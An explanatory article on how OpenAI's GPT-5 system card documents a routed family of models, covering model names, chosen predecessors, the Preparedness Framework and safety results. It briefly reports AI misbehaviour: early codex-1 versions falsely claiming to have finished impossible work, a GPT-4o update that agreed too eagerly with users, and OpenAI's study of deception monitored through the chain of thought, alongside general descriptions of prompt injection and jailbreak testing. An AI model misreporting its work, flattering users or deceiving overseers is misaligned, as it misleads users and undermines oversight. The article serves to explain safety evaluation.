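# How OpenAI documented GPT-5 as a routed system of several models

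## System cards and OpenAI's two model lines before GPT-5

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, programs that learn to generate text from very large collections of it. OpenAI released the family in August 2025. In ChatGPT, a component called a router chooses which of several GPT-5 models answers each message. The launch entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes this as "a single auto-switching system". OpenAI published one system card for the whole family and listed results separately for each model. To interpret a safety result, readers therefore need to know which model it belongs to, which test produced it, and which older model OpenAI chose for comparison. Most of the terms they need were already in use before August 2025.

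### What a system card documents

A system card is a developer's published account of a released AI system's safety tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, which covers a single model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to each trained model, listing its maker, version, intended uses and test results. They were responding to commercial face-recognition systems that made disproportionately more errors on some groups of people, which buyers could learn little about from the documentation. They included the version partly so that readers could match known bugs to the correct version of a model.

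A card of this kind works less well for a product that contains several models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues this with the example of image classifiers. The same sort of classifier may help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a description of the classifier alone leaves out what happens to its output. Meta's first system card covered how Instagram ranks its feed using several models together.

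OpenAI uses the term in a similar sense. It explained in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) that its analysis often covered the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. But no common standard governs such documents. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprints of Trust* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards with different contents, while Google relies mainly on model cards and Microsoft on what it calls transparency notes.

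Many of the figures in OpenAI's system cards describe a model on its own rather than the whole system. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, covers ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. One set of scores in the card measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the agent will read. OpenAI notes that these scores cover only the model's behaviour and leave out the product's other defences, which include automated filters and requests for the user's confirmation.

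### Fast models and reasoning models

In mid-2025 OpenAI had two lines of language models. Its developer guide, *Reasoning best practices*, separates "GPT models" from "reasoning models" and says they behave differently and need different prompts.

GPT-4o was the everyday chat model, and GPT-4o mini was a smaller, cheaper version. On 14 May 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT with GPT-4.1 mini, which free users also got once they had used up their GPT-4o allowance. The main reasoning models were o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released on 16 April 2025.

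The two lines differ in what a model generates before its answer. A chat model like GPT-4o starts on the answer immediately, while a reasoning model first generates working text called the chain of thought. OpenAI taught its models to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* says this training made o1, the first reasoning model in the line, better at splitting hard problems into simpler steps, correcting its own mistakes, and switching to another approach when the first one failed. Reasoning also takes longer. OpenAI warned users that they might wait several minutes for a reply from o3-pro, a setting of o3 that extends the reasoning.

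The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to work through OpenAI's written safety rules in its chain of thought before it answers a risky request. OpenAI credits reasoning with making these models better at resisting attempts to get around the rules. A comparison between a reasoning model and a chat model therefore reflects both the difference in type and any progress between generations.

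Paying users chose between the two lines in a menu called the model picker. In a February 2025 statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We hate the model picker as much as you do." He announced that GPT-5 would combine the two lines in one system and that OpenAI would no longer ship o3 as a separate model. By April, the company had reversed its decision about o3.

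Two of OpenAI's practices in this period complicate any comparison with the older models. First, OpenAI updated models without renaming them, so it cautions in the o3 and o4-mini card that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. It updated GPT-4o several times in the first half of 2025, and on 29 April it withdrew one update because the model had become too eager to agree with users. Second, OpenAI did not publish a separate system card for every model. One card covered both o3 and o4-mini, and when o3-pro followed in June, OpenAI referred readers to that card, saying that the underlying model was the same as o3. It published GPT-4.1's safety results on a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub.

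### The Preparedness Framework and the High level

OpenAI handles its largest risks under a separate policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The second version, dated 15 April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three capability areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which AI accelerates AI research.

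Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when they open up a new route without precedent. For biology and chemistry, High means the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what that person could have got from tools available in 2021. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

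Under the earlier scheme, used in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated risks as Low, Medium, High or Critical after taking its safeguards into account, and could release only models rated Medium or below. Version 2 drops the Low and Medium ratings, and OpenAI now judges capability and safeguards separately, so a model rated High can be in public use.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, often called a helpful-only model, because refusals would hide what the model can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide whether the threshold has been crossed or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. It then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI treats any single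 round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The group placed o3 and o4-mini below High in all three areas. Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which Fortune (2025) reported as the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk. Fortune took this to mean that the model can give novices meaningful help with a weapon, but OpenAI wrote in the agent's card that it had no definitive evidence of such an ability and was treating the launch as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that this made OpenAI's case for safety rest on its safeguards for the first time, whereas the company could previously argue that its models lacked the dangerous abilities.

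### How the recurring tests work

The everyday safety tests are much simpler. OpenAI writes prompts that ask for content its policies forbid, sorted into categories such as threatening hate or instructions for self-harm. A second language model, the grader, checks each of the tested model's responses against the relevant policy. The score, not_unsafe, is the share of responses in which the grader finds no disallowed content. Small differences in score can mean little. In April 2025, o4-mini scored 0.93 on extremist propaganda and o3 scored 1, but OpenAI explained that the category had only 30 prompts, of which o4-mini had correctly refused 28.

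A model that refused everything would also score 1, so OpenAI separately measured how often its models complied with harmless requests that touch on a sensitive subject, such as translating a sentence about bombs. o3 scored 0.84 and o4-mini scored 0.81 on this measure.

By 2025 the main collection of prompts, the Standard set, had become too easy. ChatGPT agent scored between 0.988 and 1.000 in every category, and OpenAI conceded that the set was no longer a useful measure of progress and said it planned to stop publishing it. OpenAI replaced it with the Production Benchmarks, a deliberately difficult set of conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use. Unlike most of the Standard set, these conversations run over many turns. The results for o3 show how much a model's scores depend on the choice of test. The table also includes the Challenging set, an intermediate collection from the April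 card.

| Category (not_unsafe, o3) | Standard set, April 2025 | Challenging set, April 2025 | Production Benchmarks, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.672 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1 | 0.91 | 0.779 |
| Threatening hate | 1 | 0.82 | 0.746 |
| Non-violent crime | 1 | 0.91 | 0.739 |
| Violent crime | 1 | 0.96 | 0.838 |
| Self-harm instructions | 1 | 1 | 0.894 |

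OpenAI may have adjusted o3 or the grader between April and July, but harder tests are the obvious explanation for the lower scores. The test conversations were deliberately chosen to be hard, so the last column does not show that a third of o3's replies in conversations about harassment are unsafe in general. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models on the same test. ChatGPT agent scored higher than o3 in all eleven categories, and its lowest score was 0.803.

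StrongReject deals with jailbreaks, prompts that someone has worded so as to trick a model out of refusing. The name comes from an academic benchmark by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had noticed that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced rambling or useless answers, and they built a set of 313 forbidden prompts together with a grader that measures how much an answer would actually help an attacker. Their formula is:

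score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and these ratings are then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it, and higher scores are worse for the model's developer. For an answer that isn't a refusal, ratings of 4 and 2 become 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5.

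OpenAI uses the name StrongReject for a procedure that differs from the original. In the version OpenAI describes in the agent's card, testers insert a known jailbreak into a prompt from the company's own safety tests, and the usual policy graders then score the response for not_unsafe. Unlike in the original, higher scores are better, and there is no separate scale for how useful an answer would be to an attacker. OpenAI's StrongReject figures are therefore not comparable with those in the academic literature. They were also already close to the maximum in July, when o3 scored between 0.986 and 0.997 across four categories.

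### An addendum before GPT-5

An addendum is a short document that extends an earlier system card to a new version or variant. OpenAI was using addenda before GPT-5, and it published one for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. The April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini refers to an addendum on image generation in GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) followed on 16 May. It covers Codex, an agent that writes and edits software, and the model Codex uses, codex-1, which is a version of o3 trained further on programming tasks.

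OpenAI did not expect people to use codex-1 for general chat, but it ran the Standard set because the model can hold a conversation. The model matched o3 in seven of thirteen categories and scored slightly lower in the other six. Its lowest score was 0.96. On StrongReject, codex-1 scored 0.98 and o3 scored 0.97.

The rest of the testing was specific to the product. OpenAI found that codex-1 refused 97% of requests in a large synthetic test about malware, and that it ignored 98% of prompt injections during coding tasks. Early versions tended to claim they had finished impossible work, such as editing code that did not exist. After OpenAI trained against this, the model correctly admitted failure in 85% of test cases, up from 15%.

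For severe risks, the addendum mostly refers readers to the o3 card. OpenAI argued that the extra training had not substantially changed the model's most advanced capabilities, and cited codex-1's similar performance on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests models on software problems. That is reasonable evidence about coding but not much direct evidence about biology. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that codex-1 was below High in all three areas. This reasoning matches a footnote in the framework, where OpenAI says that a fine-tuned version of a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. The footnote does not extend this to variants of a model that OpenAI already treats as High.

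## The models in the August 2025 card and their names elsewhere

OpenAI released the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 7 August 2025, the same day as the models. The card uses six labels for models that ChatGPT users and developers mostly knew by other names. In its announcements, OpenAI often wrote just "GPT-5", whichever model had produced the result.

### The six labels

gpt-5-main is the fast model that answers most messages in ChatGPT. Like GPT-4o, it is not a reasoning model. gpt-5-main-mini is a smaller fast model. OpenAI explains that once a user reaches a usage limit, "a mini version of each model" handles the remaining queries, so people get gpt-5-main-mini without choosing it.

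gpt-5-thinking is the reasoning model for harder problems. A ChatGPT message can reach it through the router, and paying users can also select it themselves. Developers use it through the API, the interface that connects their own software to OpenAI's models. gpt-5-thinking-mini is available in both places. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto Fast and Thinking modes*, ChatGPT switched users to it after they had sent 3,000 messages to the full reasoning model in a week, a limit that OpenAI had temporarily raised after criticism. OpenAI made the even smaller and faster gpt-5-thinking-nano for developers, who reach it through the API.

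gpt-5-thinking-pro is not a separate model. It is gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation that runs in parallel while the model works on an answer. OpenAI does not explain in the card how the parallel work becomes a single answer. In ChatGPT, the setting was available on the Pro plan and, according to OpenAI's release notes, the Team plan. It was missing from the API at first, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* reported. OpenAI added it on 6 October 2025, and Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 pro*, noted that it could produce more than twice as much output as the ordinary model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 pro*, the product's page for developers, gives a price twelve times that of gpt-5.

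Results for one size of model don't reliably predict results for another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) includes scores for all three sizes of the reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the full model scored 85.7%, the mini 82.3% and the nano 71.2%. But on OpenAI's internal test of hard instructions from developers, the mini scored slightly higher than the full model, at 65.8% against 64.0%.

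The mini is not just the full model with less time to reason, since the two have different knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* gives the cutoff as 31 May 2024, while *GPT-5*, OpenAI's page for the full model, gives 30 September 2024.

### The predecessors OpenAI chose

In the card, OpenAI suggests thinking of the GPT-5 models as successors to older ones, and pairs them as shown below. The last column, which is not in OpenAI's table, shows which models in each pair are reasoning models.

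| Previous model | GPT-5 model | Which of the pair reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Neither |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | Neither |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Both |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Both |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | Only gpt-5-thinking-nano |
| o3-pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | Both |

The nano pair is the only one in which a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, succeeded a model that was not one, GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano scored 50.3% on GPQA Diamond, about 21 points below gpt-5-thinking-nano. That gap reflects both the effect of reasoning and progress between generations.

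The card pairs gpt-5-main-mini with GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4.1 mini had replaced GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT almost three months before GPT-5 launched. The comparison therefore skips the model that users had just before GPT-5.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 do not appear in the table at all, even though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the main launch announcement, includes both among the models that GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT. Leaving them out can matter a good deal. In the announcement for developers, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, two public collections of open-ended factual questions. The detailed figures, from tests without web search, include GPT-4.1 as well:

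| Share of factual claims that were wrong | GPT-5 (reasoning model) | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, questions about concepts | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, questions about objects | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 2.8% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

GPT-5 is far better than o3 on all three sets, but it is clearly better than GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason, only on biographies. So much of the improvement over o3 reflects how error-prone o3 was. The comparison with o3 is still reasonable, since o3 was OpenAI's main reasoning model, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was more accurate than all of OpenAI's earlier models.

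Willison called the card's table useful and took the new API models to be a replacement for most of OpenAI's range. This fairly describes how OpenAI positioned its products. The table is most useful, though, for interpreting the test results of gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI regularly compares with GPT-4o and o3 in the body of the card.

### What ChatGPT users and developers called the models

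At launch, the menu for paying ChatGPT users offered "GPT-5" and "GPT-5 Thinking". Users who chose "GPT-5" got the whole system, because the router could still send a message to the reasoning model. OpenAI revised the menu in mid-August. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* lists the new options as Auto, Fast, Thinking mini and Thinking. "Auto" still let the router choose the model, and OpenAI advertised "Fast" as giving instant answers. By October 2025, OpenAI was calling the fast model GPT-5 Instant in its release notes.

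In ChatGPT, GPT-5 is a system of several models. Developers using the API had no router, and the name gpt-5 there refers only to the reasoning model. The table matches the three sets of names.

| Label in the card | Name in ChatGPT | Name in the API |
|---|---|---|
| None (the routed system) | GPT-5, later Auto | None |
| gpt-5-main | Fast, later GPT-5 Instant | gpt-5-chat-latest |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-5 mini (fallback only) | None |
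| gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5 Thinking, later also Thinking | gpt-5 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | GPT-5 Thinking mini, or Thinking mini | gpt-5-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | None | gpt-5-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | GPT-5 pro, or GPT-5 Thinking Pro | gpt-5-pro (from October 2025) |

Two of these matches are inferences. The first is that gpt-5-main is gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as the non-reasoning model used in ChatGPT, and gpt-5-main is the only full-size non-reasoning model in the card. On launch day, the developer Durner drew the same conclusion in *OpenAI GPT-5 release* but put a question mark after it. The match for gpt-5-main-mini is a little less certain. OpenAI told free users that they would move to "GPT-5 mini" when they reached their limit, and gpt-5-main-mini is the obvious candidate. If that is right, the name "GPT-5 mini" refers to a fast model in ChatGPT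 and a reasoning model in the API.

Developers who want quick answers from gpt-5 can lower its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The options are minimal, low, medium (the default) and high. OpenAI says that gpt-5 at minimal effort is a different model from ChatGPT's fast model and is better tuned for developers. The two also differ in how many tokens, or fragments of words, they can handle at a time. The limit is 400,000 for gpt-5, while OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*, the page for gpt-5-chat-latest, gives 128,000 for the fast model. Both cost the same per token.

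An outside test of gpt-5 at minimal effort is therefore weak evidence about gpt-5-main. Its results may also differ from the card's results for gpt-5-thinking, since behaviour can change with effort. In an informal check for gender bias, Durner had the model assign names to terms and saw the bias at minimal effort but not at medium. In the text of the card, OpenAI states the effort level for only two tests, both in the part on severe risks.

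The names confused some developers. In *GPT-5 vs GPT-5 Chat, what's the difference?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply compares gpt-5-chat-latest to chatgpt-4o-latest, an earlier API name for the model then running in ChatGPT. The writer says it is meant for experimenting, not really for developers.

Developers can request a fixed, dated snapshot of gpt-5, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but not of gpt-5-chat-latest. At launch, according to a passage Durner quoted, gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT", and OpenAI has since changed "currently" to "previously". OpenAI updated ChatGPT's fast model on 3 October 2025, so anyone who tested gpt-5-chat-latest after that date may have measured a newer model than the card's gpt-5-main.

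Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat most of these tests. OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to its retirement schedule, it will shut down gpt-5, gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-pro in the API on 11 December 2026. It is due to shut down o3 and o3-pro on the same day, although some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access afterwards.

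### Which tests covered which models

gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking take up most of the card. OpenAI put the standard safety results for the two minis and the nano in Appendix 1, which covers four tests: the Standard set, the Production Benchmarks, StrongReject, and a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. Some of the smaller models also appear here and there in the body.

The table shows the coverage as of August 2025. "Body" means that OpenAI reports a result in the main part of the card, and "proxy" means that it relies on the result for gpt-5-thinking. A dash means that OpenAI mentions no result for that model when it discusses the test.

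| Test family | main | thinking | main-mini | thinking-mini | thinking-nano | thinking-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content (Standard set and Production Benchmarks) | Body | Body | Appendix | Appendix | Appendix | Proxy |
| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | Body | Body | Appendix | Appendix | Appendix | Proxy |
| Disallowed requests with images | Body | Body | Appendix | Appendix | Appendix | Proxy |
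| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) | Body | Body | — | — | — | Proxy |
| Obeying system instructions over conflicting user messages | Body | Body | — | — | — | Proxy |
| Factual errors in typical ChatGPT conversations | Body | Body | — | — | — | Proxy |
| Factual errors on LongFact and FActScore | — | Body | — | Body | Body | Proxy |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Body | Body | — | Body | Body | Proxy |
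| Deception about the model's own reasoning or actions | — | Body | — | — | — | Proxy |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | Body | Body | — | Body | — | Proxy |
| Performance across languages, and social bias | Body | Body | — | — | — | Proxy |
| Red-teaming by outside experts | — | Body | — | — | — | — |
| Biological capability | — | Body | — | — | — | Body |
| Cybersecurity capability | — | Body | — | Body | — | — |
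| AI self-improvement | — | Body | — | Body | — | — |

gpt-5-main-mini has the thinnest record. OpenAI reports how often it produces disallowed content, but mentions no results for it on factual errors, sycophancy or health. This matters more than its small size might suggest, because it is probably the model that free users got once they had used up their allowance.

gpt-5-thinking-nano has a few results on factual accuracy, but its official predecessor is missing from the comparison. When OpenAI reports scores on SimpleQA, it includes o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o as older models and leaves out GPT-4.1-nano. A developer moving from GPT-4.1-nano to gpt-5-nano can't tell from those scores whether accuracy improved.

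OpenAI studied deception only in gpt-5-thinking, so a dash for another model is not evidence that it is safe. Part of the study used a monitor to look for signs of deception in the chain of thought, which gpt-5-main doesn't have. OpenAI acknowledges that non-reasoning models may have similar problems and that these are much harder to study without a chain of thought.

OpenAI mainly tested the reasoning models for capabilities that pose severe risks. Its decision to treat GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry formally applies to gpt-5-thinking, including in the pro setting. For cybersecurity, OpenAI concludes that the whole GPT-5 series falls below High, but the results it discusses come from gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

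OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro. It argues in the card that the results for gpt-5-thinking are "strong proxies", because pro is the same model with more computation. It had treated o3-pro in much the same way. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since both settings have the same safety training.

But the same model can give different answers when it has more computation. In the main announcement, OpenAI reported that outside experts compared gpt-5-thinking with pro on more than 1,000 realistic prompts and preferred pro 67.8% of the time, and that pro made 22% fewer major errors. Pro is therefore probably more accurate than gpt-5-thinking's factual error rates suggest. The card has no comparable evidence for disallowed content. Extra computation might help the model apply OpenAI's rules, or it might make a harmful answer more complete when the rules fail.

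OpenAI made an exception for its biological capability tests, which it ran on gpt-5-thinking-pro instead of relying on gpt-5-thinking as a proxy. It did so because parallel computation can raise scores on some tests, and because gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold.

### Tracing a "GPT-5" score

OpenAI's launch announcement lists a score of 46.2% on HealthBench Hard under the name "GPT-5", without identifying which model produced it. HealthBench is an OpenAI test that grades answers in realistic health conversations against criteria defined by physicians, and HealthBench Hard is a more difficult version.

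The card reports scores of 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking, 40.3% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 25.5% for gpt-5-main. The headline figure is therefore the reasoning model's score, and a ChatGPT user whose question goes to gpt-5-main gets a model that scored little more than half as high.

According to the announcement's note on methods, OpenAI ran all the models at high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In the API, gpt-5 defaults to medium effort, so the 46.2% doesn't apply to the default API configuration either.

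The card pairs gpt-5-thinking, which scored 46.2%, with o3, which scored 31.6%, an improvement of 14.6 points between two reasoning models. Comparing gpt-5-thinking with GPT-4o, which scored 0.0%, would make the progress look much larger, but GPT-4o is a chat model. Its like-for-like successor is gpt-5-main, which scored 25.5%.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, compared with 69.1% for o3. The GPT-5 model was again gpt-5-thinking at high effort. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not run reliably on its systems. It also gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt did not help o3.

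The card's SWE-bench run used a different setting for verbosity, which controls how long the model's answers are, from the run that scored 74.9%. OpenAI used the API's default of medium for the 74.9% result. For the card's severe-risk tests, which include SWE-bench, it used the highest verbosity the model had learned in training, which was higher than any setting available in the API at the time. OpenAI cautions that changes in verbosity can affect scores, so a different number in the card would not necessarily be an error.

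Elsewhere in the announcement, "GPT-5" means the fast model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and that "when thinking" they were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. These figures closely match the card's, in which responses with at least one major factual error were 44% less common for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o and 78% less common for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. The words "when thinking" or "with thinking" therefore reliably indicate gpt-5-thinking. A figure without them may still be for that model, as the HealthBench score shows, so the reader has to match it against the card.

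## Everyday safety results compared with GPT-4o and o3

In most of the card's everyday safety tests, OpenAI compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3. The models in each pair are of the same type, so differences in their results mainly reflect what changed between generations. gpt-5-thinking matched or beat o3 on almost every test, while gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o in some areas and did worse in others, including handling threatening hate and following system instructions.

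### Retesting the older models

As usual, OpenAI took its figures for the older models from their latest versions. This affects the comparison on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions. In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 49% of the questions correctly and 51% wrongly. The GPT-5 card lists o3 at 54% right and 46% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking at 55% right and 40% wrong. The accuracy of gpt-5-thinking is therefore six points higher than the April figure for o3, but one point higher than that of the o3 version people were using in the summer of 2025.

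Retesting is the fairer method, but it means readers shouldn't mix scores from different cards. This has since become more of a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, warns that the company's policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers should not generally treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable.

### Safe-completions, the training method the GPT-5 models share

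OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models with a new method called safe-completions. Its older method, refusal training, taught a model to either answer a request in full or refuse it, depending on whether the request was acceptable. This works well when the user's intentions are obvious, but badly for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One reads like a technical exercise, and o3 answered it with detailed specifications. The other asks for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, and o3 refused. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even for the technical version. It explained why, pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data,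 and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples of good reasoning and good answers. To make these examples, the researchers give a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and have it consult the policy before it answers. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train on what remains, so that the new model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. These steps match deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o3, but the model now has three options instead of two. It can answer directly, give only high-level guidance that stays within the policy, or refuse while explaining why and suggesting alternatives.

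The second stage is reinforcement learning. Separate grading models score each answer for helpfulness and for safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer to a question would be dangerous. With made-up numbers, it might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can without breaking the policy. Minor violations get a safety score between 0 and 1, so the penalty grows with severity.

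OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Previously, a model had to refuse any request for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and any prompt that came too close to one. The test is now whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, but it should still refuse if the user has clearly expressed an intention to cause harm. If the graders for the GPT-5 card applied the new policy, some answers that the old policy would have prohibited now count as safe, which is another reason not to compare scores across cards.

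Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. First, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. They then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. The share of safe answers from gpt-5-thinking was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

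The experiment with two matched models is the better evidence about the method, because gpt-5-thinking and o3 differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, found the following:

| Human reviewers' judgements | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
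| Matched models: how often each was the more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| o3 and gpt-5-thinking: share of answers rated safe | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| o3 and gpt-5-thinking: how often each was the more helpful | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The researchers describe the matched models as equally safe. On this evidence, the method mainly makes a model more helpful at a similar level of safety, and part of gpt-5-thinking's safety lead over o3 probably comes from its other improvements.

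Safe-completions also seem to make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the researchers graded how much harm each unsafe answer could do. They rated 14.7% of gpt-5-thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

None of these experiments included gpt-5-main, so the evidence about it has to come from the card. OpenAI explains in a shorter post, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, that it used the method in both its reasoning and its chat models, but reported results for gpt-5-thinking to make the comparison with o3 fair. The first training stage relies on a chain of thought, which gpt-5-main doesn't have, so at least part of the method must work differently in that model.

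### Disallowed content

On the Standard set, which had already become too easy, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly below o3 on one category of personal data and slightly above it on another. OpenAI considers both differences noise.

The Production Benchmarks are more informative. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking generally did as well as o3 on them or better, but that gpt-5-main fell below GPT-4o in several categories:

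| Category | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | Statistically significant | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | Better | Yes | Safe-completions cope better with ambiguous intent |
| Violent crime | Better | Yes | Safe-completions cope better with ambiguous intent |
| Threatening hate | Worse | Yes | o4-mini performs similarly, at 0.724 |
| Exploitative sexual content | Worse | Yes | The violations are of low severity |
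| Non-violent hate | Worse | No | Noise |
| Threatening harassment | Worse | No | Noise |
| Sexual content involving minors | Worse | No | Noise |

The explanation for the two gains is plausible because questions about crime are often dual-use and more than half of the prompts in the safe-completions study were about wrongdoing.

The comparison with o4-mini is a weak defence of gpt-5-main's result on threatening hate, because o4-mini is a small reasoning model and gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. For the many people who used GPT-4o as their everyday model, the new default was measurably worse in this category. The comparison does show that gpt-5-main's score was not unusual for an OpenAI model, and o3 had scored only 0.746 in the same category in July.

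OpenAI bases its explanation of the exploitative sexual content result on a manual review by its own researchers. They confirmed that the answers the grader had flagged broke the policy but judged the violations to be minor. This fits the finding that safe-completions make failures less severe, although that finding comes from reasoning models. The not_unsafe score can't show how severe the violations were, because it counts minor and serious ones the same way.

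The regressions do not seem to be an unavoidable result of safe-completions. Yuan and colleagues found gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 on erotic content, hateful content and wrongdoing. The cause may be something specific to the fast model, or GPT-4o may have been unusually strong in these categories. The three differences that OpenAI attributes to noise were all declines. They could be due to chance, but their lack of statistical significance does not show that performance stayed the same. OpenAI promised improvements in every category, particularly the two with significant regressions.

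On requests that combine text and images, gpt-5-thinking generally scored slightly higher than o3, and gpt-5-main generally scored the same as GPT-4o or slightly higher. OpenAI also found little change on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 13 languages.

OpenAI used a test called BBQ to look for social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous and have no correct answer, so a model that picks an answer may be relying on a stereotype. In others, the context supplies the answer. gpt-5-main did slightly better than GPT-4o on the ambiguous questions and about as well on the others. gpt-5-thinking was level with o3 on the ambiguous questions but slightly worse on the others.

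### Jailbreaks

The jailbreak results come from OpenAI's own version of StrongReject, in which higher scores are better.

| Type of request (not_unsafe) | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
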